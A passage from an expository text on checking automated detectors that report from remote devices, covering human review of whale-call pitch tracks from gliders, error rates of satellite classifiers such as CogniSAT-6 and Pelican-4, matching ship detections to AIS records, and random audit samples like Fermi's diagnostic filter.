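On shore, an analyst looks through the tracks and the software's classifications on a web page, one 15-minute period at a time, and scores each species as "detected", "possibly detected" or "not detected". Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent near real-time passive acoustic monitoring for baleen whales*, put the same system on a buoy off Massachusetts. Their analyst usually reviewed the data between 7 and 10 in the morning, and the results were online within minutes.

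Because the software traces a sound before classifying it, it also sends tracks of sounds that match nothing in its library. An analyst can therefore correct some misses as well as false reports. This is a big advantage over AMARO, whose users could request thumbnails only of ships it had reported. Humpbacks, for example, change their songs from year to year, and in 2012 the gliders picked up a song whose notes were missing from the library. The software did not count those notes, but their pattern was unmistakable in the pitch tracks. The operator could also update the library during a mission, since 30 call types take up less than 4 kilobytes.

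### Ninety-five false sei whale calls

The 2013 paper reports the system's first test, in which two gliders spent three weeks in the Gulf of Maine. The software classified 26,027 calls, 579 of them as sei whale calls. An operator with only these counts might have concluded that sei whales were calling about 13 times a day near each glider. But the gliders also sent pitch tracks for 95 of the 579 calls. A sei whale's call falls from about 80 to 35 Hz in 1.4 seconds, and none of the tracks looked much like that. The team started to doubt the classifications within days. The recovered recordings confirmed that all 95 were wrong, mostly because of noise. The false detection rate was 46% for humpback calls, 15% for right whale calls and 9% for fin whale calls.

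A few false calls matter less if the operator only wants to know whether a species is present. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of calls per 15-minute period for each species. They chose these minimums using data from one glider and tested them on 74 periods from the other, without human review. The paper gives percentages and the numbers of correct reports, from which the other counts can be calculated.

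| | Right whale | Humpback | Fin whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with calls | 51 | 61 | 15 |
| Correctly reported | 38 | 23 | 11 |
| Missed | 26% | 62% | 27% |
| Periods without calls | 23 | 13 | 59 |
| Falsely reported | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Share falsely reported | 4% | 23% | 0% |
| One minus precision | 3% | 12% | 0% |

The 4%, 23% and 0% are false positive rates, because they are shares of the periods without calls, but later work quotes them as false detection rates. The difference between the two rates is largest for humpbacks, because they called during most of the test and left only 13 periods in which a false report was possible. All 74 periods come from one day, so the same few whales and the same weather affected many of them.

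### Human review against recovered recordings

Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Slocum Gliders Provide Accurate Near Real-Time Estimates of Baleen Whale Presence*, tested human review with much more data. A glider spent nearly four months in the Gulf of Maine in each of 2015 and 2016, and Bonnell scored its pitch tracks. After each mission, Bonnell also scored the recordings, by ear and from spectrograms. The table treats the scores from the recordings as the truth and leaves out periods with a "possibly detected" score in either review.

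| | Right whale | Humpback | Sei whale | Fin whale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with calls | 68 | 1,731 | 1,060 | 1,071 |
| Correctly reported | 36 | 1,146 | 432 | 386 |
| False reports | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Periods missed | 47% | 34% | 59% | 64% |
| Days missed | 18% | 17% | 22% | 24% |

Only 4 of the 2,004 reports were false. None led to a false report for a whole day, because the same species was calling at another time that day. Even if the reports were independent, zero errors in 36 right whale reports would be compatible with a false detection rate of up to 8%.

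There are probably few false reports because pitch tracks show analysts the context around each call. Humpbacks often make a rising call that closely resembles a right whale's. Under the written protocol, analysts distrust such a call when there are humpback notes around it, unless its loudness or timing clearly sets it apart. Software that classifies each call separately can't use the surrounding notes.

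The effect of human review on misses is less clear. The share of missed periods rose from 26% with the automatic thresholds of 2012 to 47% with human review for right whales, and from 27% to 64% for fin whales, but fell from 62% to 34% for humpbacks. Human review could plausibly increase misses, because the protocol encourages analysts to report a species only on strong evidence. But the two studies took place in different seasons and parts of the gulf. On the buoy, the same analyst using the same protocol missed 27% of periods with fin whales and 61% of those with humpbacks, almost exactly the shares that the automatic thresholds missed. Location and whale behaviour may therefore matter as much as whether an analyst or an automatic threshold makes the decision.

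The chance that a day without a report is a missed detection also depends on the species. Daily recall was similar for right whales (82%) and humpbacks (83%). But right whales had called on only 5 of their 115 days without a report (4%), while humpbacks had called on 26 of 36 (72%), because humpbacks were calling on almost every day of the study.

Leaving out the "possibly detected" periods makes recall look better. Bonnell gave this score to 68 periods for right whales. The recordings showed that right whales were calling in 21 of them and not in 26, and the other 21 remained uncertain. If the 21 periods with calls count as misses, recall falls from 53% to 40%. An operator who acted on every "possibly detected" would raise recall to 64%, with 57 correct reports in total, but would add at least 26 false ones. That might be worthwhile if the response is to send a plane to look, but less so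 if it is to slow down every ship in the area.

The comparison also covers only periods for which the glider sent at least 3.75 minutes of pitch tracks. This excluded about a quarter of the periods Bonnell reviewed in 2015. The excluded periods were probably the busiest, because many sounds in a short time use up the hourly limit. Recall may have been lower in those periods.

### Agreement among three analysts

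In spring 2016, a glider belonging to the US Naval Oceanographic Office sent pitch tracks from the same area for a month. Three people independently scored 714 periods. One was an experienced analyst. The other two had reviewed whale recordings but never pitch tracks, and they learned the protocol in a few days.

The novices agreed with the experienced analyst on 98% or more of the scores for right, sei and fin whales. High agreement was easy to reach because those species were rare or absent. The table shows how often someone would have agreed with the analyst by giving every period the same score.

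| | Right whale | Humpback | Sei whale | Fin whale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the two novices | 99% | 83–84% | 98% | 98% |
| Agreement with one constant score | 100% | 73% | 94% | 96% |

The experienced analyst detected no right whales, so the 99% doesn't show whether the three analysts would agree on a real one. The humpback result is the lowest, but it is better evidence of skill because an analyst who gave every period the same score would have done much worse. Humpbacks are harder to score consistently because their songs vary. When the analysts repeated the work a year later without their old scores, they matched those scores on 87–94% of the humpback periods.

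For humpbacks, a novice and the experienced analyst gave opposite scores ("detected" and "not detected") in 4–6% of periods, so one of them must have been wrong each time. Sound recording was not permitted on the Navy glider, so the scores could not be checked against audio, and all three analysts could have misread the same track.

The analysts probably share some mistakes, because all three worked from the same traces and the experienced analyst had helped train the other two. The web page also shows the software's classification next to a track, which may influence a hesitant analyst. Bonnell scored both the traces and the recordings, so even the comparison between them is not fully independent. If Bonnell regularly mistook one kind of humpback call for a right whale, the error could appear in both sets of scores and count as a correct report.

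Analysts at different organisations may not be independent either. Transport Canada's *Using passive acoustic monitoring from gliders for near real-time detection* thanks Bonnell and Baumgartner for advice on interpreting difficult call records. Asking the most experienced people is sensible, but a second organisation's confirmation may then rest partly on the same judgement as the first.

### Days with few calls

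Errors also affect some whales more than others. Davis, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Long-term passive acoustic recordings track the changing distribution*, ran the LFDCS software on 35,600 days of archived recordings from the western North Atlantic. Analysts checked every call the software classified as a right whale's and confirmed right whales on 2,527 days.

The team compared the results at three sites with earlier, more detailed analyses and found that they had missed 31% of the days with right whales. At the site in the Gulf of Maine, where people had counted the calls by hand, the missed days had a median of 7 calls and the detected days a median of 259. The team had counted a day only if it had three confirmed calls, but they would still have missed 25% of the days if they had required only one. The true share of missed days may be higher than 31%, because the earlier analyses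 for the southern sites relied on people checking the output of another detector and would omit any day that both detectors missed.

The glider study shows a similar pattern. On days when fin whales called, they did so in about eight of the scored periods on average, and the analyst missed 64% of the periods with calls. If the misses had been independent and the calls evenly spread across those days, the analyst would have missed only about 3% of the days, but the actual share was 24%. The misses were apparently concentrated on days with few calls. In the buoy study, missed days were significantly associated with low calling rates in all four species.

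This becomes a bias when some groups of whales call less than others. Davis and colleagues point out that mothers with calves are quieter and that right whales call less while foraging. A map of detections would therefore show fewer whales in a nursery area than in a place where the same number of whales call often. Correcting the map would take a separate estimate of recall for each group or area.

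### Sounds that leave no trace

The analyst cannot catch some errors because the device selects the evidence. The software traces only tones at least 11 decibels above the background. During the one-day test in 2012, humpbacks were calling almost all the time, but many calls were too faint to trace. The detector also stopped whenever the glider was at the surface, which was 16% of the mission.

The hourly limit removes many more. In 2015, the glider traced about 2.1 million sounds and sent 20% of the tracks, and in 2016 it sent 16%. These are not random samples, because a passing ship that produces hundreds of traceable tones early in the hour may leave no room for a whale that calls later. A random sample of the unreported sound would show what the selection misses, but the gliders do not send one.

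The software also determines what each piece of evidence contains. A pitch track keeps the frequency and loudness of one tone but leaves out overtones, echoes and the surrounding noise. If the software joins two overlapping calls into one line, the analyst will see a single strange call and may reject it. Clicks like those of beaked whales are not tones, so a system that sends only pitch tracks is unsuitable for them.

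A noisy platform can make these losses much worse. Baumgartner, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Near real-time detection of low-frequency baleen whale calls*, tried to detect whales from an unmanned surface vehicle. They reduced the noise of water flowing past the hydrophones but could not suppress the sound of breaking waves. Over 37 days, the vehicle greatly underestimated how often sei, fin and right whales were present, compared with a moored buoy. The DMON/LFDCS buoys also transmit background noise levels, and such input statistics can at least show an analyst that a day without detections was noisy.

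Even recovered recordings can miss whales, because they capture only calls made within range. In 2012, observers on a ship saw a sei whale within 20 km of a glider. A later search of the recordings from 12 hours before to 12 hours after the sighting found no sei whale calls, so even a perfect detector would have missed it. The range is also uncertain. *Acoustic detection range of right whale upcalls identified in near-real time* (2022) describes using a separate group of hydrophones to measure it for a glider and a buoy.

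### Pitch tracks and speed limits

By 2025, analysts' decisions about pitch tracks directly affected shipping and fishing. Gliders have surveyed the shipping lanes in Canada's Gulf of St. Lawrence since 2020, and a confirmed right whale triggers a mandatory speed limit of 10 knots for 15 days. In the first four years, the gliders detected right whales on 30 of 580 survey days, which caused 194 days of slowdowns. Detections can also close fishing areas of about 2,000 square kilometres. In the United States, acoustic detections triggered or extended 154 voluntary slow zones over a similar period, a third from gliders and the rest from buoys.

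If the daily recall of 82% from the Gulf of Maine also applied in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, right whales called near the gliders on about 37 days instead of 30, but recall probably varied over the year. Gliders led to two to five times as many slowdowns as aircraft did in summer and autumn, but they were less effective in spring, when migrating whales call less. Mothers also call less than other whales do in the calving grounds off the southeastern United States, where gliders started work in 2023, and mothers and calves most need the protection of ship warnings. Aircraft can see silent whales, so it makes sense to keep using both.

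The review has changed little since the early studies. U.S. Navy Marine Species Monitoring's *Mid-Atlantic Autonomous Passive Acoustic Monitoring* describes a project that moved from gliders to buoys, with analysts verifying detections every day. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Autonomous Real-time Marine Mammal Detections* has a page for a glider mission that lists the analyst's name and each species' daily results. With the analyst's name, readers can notice if a change in the results coincides with a change of analyst.

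Another team built a system that prioritises sounds and sends their context to shore. *Near real time marine mammal monitoring from gliders* reports that all its validated detections of right, fin and blue whales were correct. The result comes from a simulation that repeated a 2018 trial with improved settings, so it may be somewhat optimistic for a new mission. The share of missed whales again depended on the length of the counting period.

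### Crops and thumbnails

For images, the closest equivalent to a pitch track is a crop, a small piece cut out around a detection. If CogniSAT-6 had sent a crop with each of the 142 ships it reported off Khor Fakkan, an analyst could have looked through them in a few minutes and rejected most of the rocks and waves mistaken for ships. At 5 m per pixel, a crop of 64 by 64 pixels covers 320 m on each side, enough for almost any ship if well centred. With three colour bands and one byte per value, each crop takes up about 12 kilobytes, so all 142 would total 1.7 megabytes, less than 0.4% of the full 32-band scene.

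Like AMARO's thumbnails, these crops would reveal a missed ship only if it happened to lie next to a detected one. The satellite could also send crops of objects that scored just below the threshold, similar to the tracks of unclassified sounds, but these would still leave out ships that the model scored very low. A simple rule that selects every bright patch on dark water, regardless of the model's score, would include more of these ships. Sending all the crops in random order without labels would also make the analyst less likely to agree with the model out of habit.

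A thumbnail shows the whole scene in less detail. If the satellite reduced a CogniSAT-6 scene to 100 by 100 pixels in one band, the thumbnail would take up 10 kilobytes, slightly less than one crop. Each pixel would cover 190 m, so most ships would disappear, but the analyst could see clouds, the coastline and perhaps a large plume of smoke that the model had not reported. A single 300-byte message could hold a one-bit thumbnail of only about 49 by 49 pixels.

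Context can matter as much for images as for whale calls. In a tight crop, the end of a jetty may look just like a ship, and the analyst may make the same mistake as the model. A wider crop that covers 640 m at 10 m per pixel takes the same 12 kilobytes and might show the rest of the jetty, but a small fishing boat would shrink to one or two pixels.

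## CogniSAT-6 and Pelican-4: checking short reports against later images and other records

A crop or thumbnail has to travel over the same slow link as the report it supports. If the operator can wait, the satellite can store the whole image and send it later over a faster connection to a ground station. *Demonstrating Onboard Inference for Earth Science Applications with Spectral Analysis Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues, 2024) describes how JPL and Ubotica planned to do this on CogniSAT-6. The satellite would photograph a scene, classify it on board and send a summary through other satellites. After the experiment, it would send the complete image and the classification of every pixel by ordinary downlink.

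*Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the speed of the link through other satellites in kilobytes per second. At 1 kilobyte per second, a 460-megabyte scene with all 32 bands would take more than five days to send, and a 300-byte summary would take less than a second. *One Year of CogniSAT-6* (Byrne, 2025), a company account from Ubotica, puts the time from taking a picture to delivering the result at 10 minutes.

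When the full image arrives, the team can rerun the same model on it on the ground to test whether the onboard computer worked correctly. Somebody has to label the image to check whether the classification itself is correct. The labels can also reveal misses, as long as the operator downloads some scenes in which the model detected nothing.

The full image comes too late for anyone who has to act on the ten-minute message. It mainly helps the operator decide how far to trust later messages, and only while the model and conditions stay similar.

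### Test labels from a formula

Before the models flew, Zilberstein and colleagues scored them on test images. The overlap in the table is the area marked as cloud, water or heat in both the model's output and the labels, divided by the area marked in either.

| | Clouds | Surface water | Thermal events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Overlap | 90.6% | 70.7% | 97.2% |

CogniSAT-6 had only recently launched, so the team had few of its images. The data sets held 190 scenes from Menut, another Open Cosmos satellite, and several hundred from satellites of the company Planet. The scores are therefore weak evidence about a domain gap like Kanyini's.

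To make the cameras more alike, the software stretches the brightness of each band. If q₁ and q₉₉ are the values below which 1% and 99% of the band's pixels lie, a pixel p becomes

p′ = v_min + (v_max − v_min) × (p − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁)

and the software cuts off anything outside the range from v_min to v_max. This corrects for a camera that is generally too dark. But it also removes the difference in overall brightness between a scene full of cloud and a scene full of dark forest, since both end up covering the same range. The model then has to rely on texture and on how the stretched bands relate to one another.

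The labels came mostly from formulas, like the draft labels for Kanyini's images. For water, the team calculated an index from green and near-infrared light:

NDWI = (green − near-infrared) / (green + near-infrared)

A lake that reflects 8% of green and 2% of near-infrared light scores 0.6, while grass that reflects 10% and 40% scores −0.6. The team then set the threshold for each scene with an automatic method that splits the scene's values into two groups. This method splits almost any scene, including one with no water, where the darker group may be shadows. For clouds, the team measured how far each pixel's blue and red values lay from a line typical of clear sky. Planet's scenes already came with cloud masks, and thermal events had fixed thresholds.

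People then checked the labels. Zilberstein and colleagues note that without longer wavelengths, snow, shorelines and other bright objects interfere with cloud classification, and shadows and urban areas interfere with water mapping. A person looking at the same four bands may also struggle to distinguish snow from cloud. The 97.5% therefore measures agreement with a corrected formula, which may differ somewhat from accuracy about what was actually in the scene.

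The 99.9% accuracy for thermal events depends on an unusual test set. Errors made up 0.12% of all pixels and 2.85% of the pixels that either the model or the labels marked as hot, so those marked pixels must have been about 4% of the test set. In OroraTech's test data, fire fills only about 0.01% of pixels. If half of the errors were false alarms and fire were as rare as in OroraTech's data, only about 14% of the pixels the model marked as hot would be correct.

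The cloud scores are slightly inconsistent. Zilberstein and colleagues also report an overlap of 91.4% for clear pixels. If all three scores came from the same pool of pixels, the two overlaps would imply an accuracy of about 95%, not the reported 97.5%. The team may have averaged some scores over images. For a cloud filter, this difference matters less than which scenes the errors affect.

### Valencia and the Palisades fire

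The first models had run on CogniSAT-6 by October 2024. *Rapid Multi-Mission Deployment of Convolutional Neural Network and Spectral Algorithm Flight Software* (Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 30 runs by March 2025, with two models each for clouds, surface water and thermal activity. On 2 November 2024, the satellite reported that 21% of an area near Valencia was flooded. On 11 January 2025, it classified smoke plumes from the Palisades fire in Los Angeles.

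These reports are useful, but Zilberstein and colleagues give no accuracy figures for them. If the water model was wrong on 12.7% of pixels over Valencia, as it was in the preflight test, the true share of water could be from 8% to 34%. It is probably closer to 21%, because the extremes would require all the errors to go in the same direction. The model also maps all surface water, so someone has to subtract permanent water, such as the large lagoon south of the city, to get the flooded share.

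With the full image, an analyst could estimate the share of water much more accurately, to within about four percentage points, by labeling 400 random pixels. Another satellite's flood map could serve as a second record, but its date would have to be close to that of the CogniSAT-6 image. The flood struck on 29 October, and a map from the next day would probably show more water than CogniSAT-6 could have imaged four days after the flood.

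Both events were already famous when the satellite photographed them. A model that detected smoke in every picture would also have succeeded over Los Angeles, so the result doesn't help estimate the false positive rate. The team would need pictures of similar places on ordinary days to estimate that rate.

According to Byrne, CogniSAT-6 had run its models more than 100,000 times by March 2025, and Ubotica had sent it tens of software updates. The number of runs is good evidence that the hardware is reliable, but not that the models are accurate, and any of the updates may have changed their error rates.

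### Scenes that never reach the archive

PhiSat-1 is the simplest example of a classifier that decides which data are kept. Intel, which made the satellite's AI chip, says that PhiSat-1 at first saved every image along with the model's decision on whether it was cloudy. The team on the ground could compare the two and count the model's right and wrong decisions for both cloudy and clear scenes. After this initial check, the plan was to send only useful pixels, which saves bandwidth but removes the evidence of any clear scenes the model wrongly rejects. The satellite launched on 2 September 2020, so if the initial check lasted only a few weeks, it included little northern snow.

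Suppose a satellite passes over 900 scenes, and clouds block the view in two-thirds of them, the upper figure in NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). Suppose also that its cloud filter lets through 5% of the cloudy scenes, and rejects 5% of the clear scenes without snow and 70% of the clear scenes with snow.

| | Passed over | Kept |
|---|---|---|
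| Cloudy | 600 | 30 |
| Clear, without snow | 240 | 228 |
| Clear, with snow | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 900 | 276 |

Of the 276 scenes the operator receives, 246 (89%) are clear. As with Kanyini's tiles, this percentage doesn't account for the clear scenes the filter discarded. Here it discarded 54 of 300, and 42 of those had snow. Snow appeared in 20% of all the clear scenes the satellite captured, but in only 7% of those in the archive. A researcher who used the archive to estimate snow cover would get about a third of the true figure, even if every picture in it were labeled correctly.

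Retraining on the archive would not solve the problem either. The filter already classifies the archive's 18 snowy scenes correctly, and the 42 it needs to learn from are gone. A test set from the same archive would also lack those 42 scenes, so the new model's score on it would be too high.

In dynamic targeting, the onboard result also determines where the satellite looks next. CogniSAT-6 tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs ground that it will pass over 60 to 90 seconds later. As Chien and colleagues describe, a model marks the clouds in this picture, and the software calculates the cloud cover at each position across the satellite's path. It then selects the strip with the least cloud and looks up the roll angle needed to photograph it. According to NASA JPL, the satellite can cancel the picture if the view ahead is too cloudy.

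The first flight test, in mid-July 2025, took less than 90 seconds and involved no human intervention. Tests continued until September and showed that a small satellite without a separate forward-looking camera can avoid clouds in time. NASA JPL describes cloud avoidance as "now proven", but a fair score would also have to include the places the satellite avoided.

An analyst can check a decision to photograph a place by seeing whether it was clear in the final picture, but a cloudy picture may have several causes. In 90 seconds, the Earth's rotation can move the ground sideways by up to 42 km, more than twice the width of a nominal scene. The team calculates the correction in advance, but a large enough error would make the satellite photograph ground that the model had never assessed. A cloud drifting at 10 m a second would also move 900 m in that time.

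The steep angle caused another problem in flight. The camera reads its colour bands one after another, and at 50 degrees the bands no longer lined up, so Chien and colleagues temporarily switched to a model that used only one band. The team found the misalignment by looking at real pictures, since a good score on test images from other satellites cannot rule out this kind of fault.

A cancelled picture is harder to check than a deleted one. To check its deletions, PhiSat-1 could go back to saving every image for a month, but CogniSAT-6 never takes the pictures it cancels. The image taken at an angle may be the only record, and the satellite reads out only part of its data to save time. The most direct remedy is to photograph a random share of the rejected scenes anyway, much as physicists keep a random sample of data from the Fermi telescope and the CMS detector.

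The Japanese satellite GOSAT-2 already avoids clouds in routine operation (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2024, *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*). *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (Kangaslahti, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an increase in its clear-sky observations by a factor of 1.8. For many purposes, this large gain will outweigh the loss of some clear scenes. But the factor counts only the observations GOSAT-2 made, so it could be just as high if the instrument mistook every snowfield for cloud and skipped it.

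Kangaslahti and colleagues' own work is a simulation. Their planner combines a forward view with data from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth. It collected 99.9% of the maximum possible value in the basic cloud-avoidance task. They assumed the forward view was always right, so this score measures how well the planner used the information and doesn't account for errors by the cloud classifier.

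Planners can also introduce selection on purpose. In another of their tasks, a clear pixel with 10,000 inhabitants per square kilometre is worth ten times as much as an uninhabited one. An archive from such a satellite would contain far too many cities to be representative of the area it passes over. Because the rule is known, a researcher can sometimes correct for it, which is much harder to do for an unknown tendency to reject snow.

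Their geostationary data could also be used to check cancelled scenes independently. Over the Americas, the data include a cloud mask every 10 minutes with 2 km pixels, about 90 of which cover a CogniSAT-6 scene. The satellite would only have to send the time, place and decision for each scene. At 12 bytes per scene, 25 scenes would fit into one 300-byte message. The operator could then count how many cancelled scenes were clear according to the mask.

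The nearest mask would be from at most 5 minutes before or after the image, but a cloud moving at 10 m a second can drift 3 km in that time. The comparison would so work well for a completely clear or overcast scene and badly for scattered small clouds. The geostationary satellites also have infrared bands that CogniSAT-6 lacks, so their masks are less likely to confuse snow with cloud in the same places. If the mask differs from CogniSAT-6's result mainly over mountains in winter, someone should check the images.

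### Eighty percent at one airport

Planet's first onboard aircraft detection raises the simpler problem of what its accuracy figure means. On 25 March 2026, the company's Pelican-4 satellite photographed an airport at Alice Springs, Australia, and ran a model on an Nvidia Jetson Orin to find the aeroplanes. Planet (2026) reports "80% detection accuracy on raw imagery" for this detection and says it is working to improve precision and recall.

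Planet does not give the number of aeroplanes or say what the 80% measures. If it is recall, the model could have found 16 of 20 aeroplanes and also marked 16 sheds as aeroplanes, which would make its precision only 50%. The figure could instead be precision, in which case the model might have missed half the aeroplanes. Ordinary accuracy is hard to define here because there is no natural count of places without an aeroplane.

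The margin of error also depends on the number of aeroplanes. If the figure means 8 out of 10, the 95% range for similar aeroplanes runs from 44% to 97%. If it means 40 out of 50, the range is 66% to 90%. Both ranges understate the uncertainty because all the aeroplanes come from one picture, and the results may be a poor guide to performance at a cloudy airport in Norway.

This was an early demonstration, and Planet doesn't claim that 80% is the model's general accuracy. The company has the image on the ground, so its staff can count the aeroplanes by eye. Once the satellite sends only a list of positions, which Planet hopes customers will receive within minutes, the operator will need another record of what was at the airport to check it against.

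Most airliners broadcast their position by transponder in flight, but parked aircraft usually have their transponders switched off, so transponder data is less useful for checking detections at an airport. Alice Springs is particularly difficult because airlines store unused aeroplanes there in the dry desert air. If the operator trusted the transponder data, a model that found every stored aeroplane would seem to have produced dozens of false alarms. The airport's own parking records would be a much better check.

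For aircraft in the air, the main difficulty is matching reports to other records. An aeroplane flying at 800 km/h covers 220 m in a second, so the clocks have to agree closely. Height also shifts the aeroplane's apparent position. If the camera looks 30 degrees away from vertical, an aeroplane 10 km up appears nearly 6 km from the point on the ground directly below it.

### Matching ships with their transponders

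Ships are easier to match than aircraft, and some large claims about them need an independent record. SatNews' *Ubotica Achieves Breakthrough in Live Earth Intelligence with CogniSAT-6* (2024) reports that the system "detected every vessel" in a 20 by 40 km area near Jeddah within 90 seconds. Ubotica measured this processing time on a flatsat, a ground copy of the satellite, rather than on the satellite itself. Checking that the model found every vessel requires a list of vessels that doesn't come from the model. If the model outperformed human vision, as Ubotica also claims, a person looking at the same picture could not supply that list.

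The usual list of ships comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and size. International rules require it on passenger ships and most larger cargo ships. Comparing AIS data with CogniSAT-6's reports would need no extra data from the satellite, because each report contains a position and the operator knows when the satellite took the picture.

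The operator first calculates where each ship was when the picture was taken. A moving ship normally broadcasts every few seconds, and one at anchor every three minutes, but receivers miss many messages in crowded waters or far from land. A ship moving at 15 knots travels about 460 m in a minute, so if its last message is five minutes old, it may be 2.3 km from its recorded position. Interpolating between a message before the picture and one after it is therefore better than using the last message alone.

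The operator then has to choose how far apart two positions can be and still count as a match. A ship's antenna may be more than 100 m from the ship's centre, and errors in the satellite's estimate of where it was pointing add to the difference. If the tolerance is too small, one correctly detected ship will count as both a miss and a false alarm. If it is too large, false alarms will match ships that happen to be nearby.

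The second problem would be serious off Khor Fakkan, where CogniSAT-6 reported 142 ships. If 142 real ships were spread at random over a 19 km square, a false alarm would have a ship within 200 m about 5% of the time, within 500 m about 27% of the time, and within 1 km about 71% of the time. The operator can reduce the problem by allowing each ship to match only one report and by comparing the reported length and direction with those in the AIS record. To estimate how many chance matches remain, the operator can shift all the AIS positions by a few kilometres and match them again.

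Reports without a matching transponder signal are the most interesting and the hardest to interpret. Byrne says CogniSAT-6 can help identify "dark ships" by combining its detections with AIS, but doesn't say how many reports matched. An unmatched report may come from a ship that has switched off its transponder, a small fishing boat that never had one, or a wave. If the operator calls all of them dark ships, it will count false alarms as suspicious vessels. Sending an image crop with each unmatched report would be a good use of a few kilobytes.

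If the satellite didn't report a ship that appears in the AIS record, the ship may have been under a cloud or may have broadcast a false position. The operator should exclude cloudy areas before calculating recall and state how many ships this removes. Otherwise, recall will reflect cloud cover as well as the model's quality.

A second satellite can photograph ships that broadcast nothing. NASA JPL describes plans in which one satellite's results determine where a following satellite looks. The second satellite's images can then confirm or reject the first's alarms, but they don't cover places where the first satellite missed something. Images that the second satellite would have taken anyway are therefore much better for measuring recall.

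Instruments on the ground can be used to check reports of floods, fires and clouds, just as transponders can be used for other reports. A river gauge gives the water level at one point every few minutes, and a weather station can record whether the sky above it is clear. These readings are usually very reliable for that point, but a satellite pixel may cover a much larger area. Stations are also more common near towns, so a good score there may not apply to remote regions.

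### Estimating what both sources missed

With two independent lists, an operator can estimate how many objects neither of them contains. Suppose the satellite reports 80 ships, all of them confirmed as real, and AIS lists 100 ships in the same area. Sixty ships are in both lists. If the AIS ships are representative of all ships, the satellite's recall is about 60 out of 100, or 60%. It found 80 ships, so the total must be about

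80 / 0.60 = 80 × 100 / 60 ≈ 133

The two lists together contain 120 different ships, which leaves about 13 that both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and count how many of the fish in a second catch are marked.

AIS doesn't have to be complete for this to work. In the example, it covers only 75% of ships, because 60 of the 80 ships the satellite reported also appear in AIS. But the estimate is reliable only if ships missing from AIS are as easy for the satellite to detect as ships in AIS. Chance also limits its precision, since a sample of 100 ships gives a 95% range for recall of about 50% to 69%.

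Matching errors change the result considerably. If the tolerance is too small and the operator finds only 50 of the 60 matches, estimated recall falls to 50% and the estimated total rises to 160. Ten chance matches added to the 60 real ones would raise estimated recall to 70% and lower the total to 114. The operator also has to confirm the satellite's reports first, because leaving 20 false alarms among 100 reports would raise the estimated total to 167.

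The more serious problem is that both sources tend to miss the same ships. Small boats cover only a few pixels in an image and often have no transponder. With the following numbers, the two lists are the same as before, although 200 ships are present.

| | Large ships | Small boats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually present | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Reported by the satellite | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Listed in AIS | 96 | 4 | 100 |
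| In both lists | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The operator would still calculate a total of 133 and a recall of 60%. The true recall is 40%, and 80 ships are missing from both lists instead of 13. The formula fails because almost all the AIS ships are large, and the satellite detects large ships much more often than small ones. The 60% estimate is close to the true recall for large ships, 63%, but far above the 6% recall for small boats.

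Calculating the estimate separately for each size helps. For large ships, 75 × 96 / 60 gives the correct total of 120. For small boats, there are no matches, so the formula would divide by zero. This is better than getting 133 because the operator can see that AIS cannot be used to count small boats here. A patrol boat or a high-resolution picture of part of the area would be more suitable.

The same method gives a suspiciously good result for the wildfire comparison by Rötzer and colleagues. OroraTech's model detected 106 fire clusters and VIIRS detected 136, with 103 detected by both. The estimated total is 106 × 136 / 103, or about 140. The two lists together contain 139 clusters, so this would mean that only one cluster was missed by both instruments.

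That seems unlikely, because both instruments detect heat from orbit and can both miss a small fire or one under thick cloud. They also observed the scene within ten minutes of each other, so a fire that had died down by then would be missing from both lists. Reports from fire crews would cover a smaller area and arrive more slowly, but they would better show how many small fires the satellites miss.

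## Fermi and CMS: keeping a random sample of what the filter rejects

Two lists of fires or ships give a poor estimate of the total when both omit the same ones. An operator can avoid this problem with an audit sample, a set of raw inputs that the device sends by a known random rule, including ones in which the model detected nothing. Physicists have long used such samples because some of their instruments produce far more data than anyone can send or store. The main telescope on NASA's Fermi satellite and the CMS detector at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, automatically discard most of their data but keep a small random sample of what they would otherwise discard.

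### Six tests for a gamma ray

Fermi's Large Area Telescope (LAT) has observed gamma rays from orbit since 2008. A gamma ray that enters it turns into an electron and a positron, which leave tracks in layers of silicon and deposit their energy in a calorimeter below. Tiles around the outside produce a signal when a charged particle passes through them, but normally not when a gamma ray does. Most of the particles that reach the telescope are charged cosmic rays, and the team has to reject all but about one in a million of them.

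When three pairs of silicon layers in a row register a signal, for example, the electronics read out the whole detector. Physicists call each readout an event. *The Large Area Telescope on the Fermi Gamma-ray Space Telescope Mission* (2009) puts the rate at 2,000 to 4,000 events a second, of which the satellite can send about 400. Ackermann, Ajello and colleagues (2012), in *The Fermi Large Area Telescope On Orbit*, describe the onboard gamma-ray filter, which uses fixed rules instead of a trained model. It applies six tests in this order:

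1. Reject the event if the tile signals look like a cosmic ray and the calorimeter signal is weak.
2. Accept it if the calorimeter measured more than 20 GeV.
3. Reject it if the tiles with a signal are next to the silicon that started the readout, unless the energy is above 350 MeV.
4. Reject it if there is a lot of energy in the calorimeter but the silicon signals are unlikely to form a track.
5. Reject it if a rough track points to a tile with a signal, unless the energy is high (typically above 5 GeV).
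6. Reject it if there is no track at all.

The quickest tests come first, and the software stops as soon as one of them settles the matter. About 350 events a second pass.

### One event in 250, whatever the filter decides

A second program, the diagnostic filter, examines the same events and passes one in 250 of them, regardless of the gamma-ray filter's result. It also passes two clock-triggered readouts a second, whether or not a particle has arrived. Together these make up about 20 events a second, or roughly 5% of what the satellite sends. *The Fermi Large Area Telescope* (2022) still gives the sampling rate as nominally one in 250.

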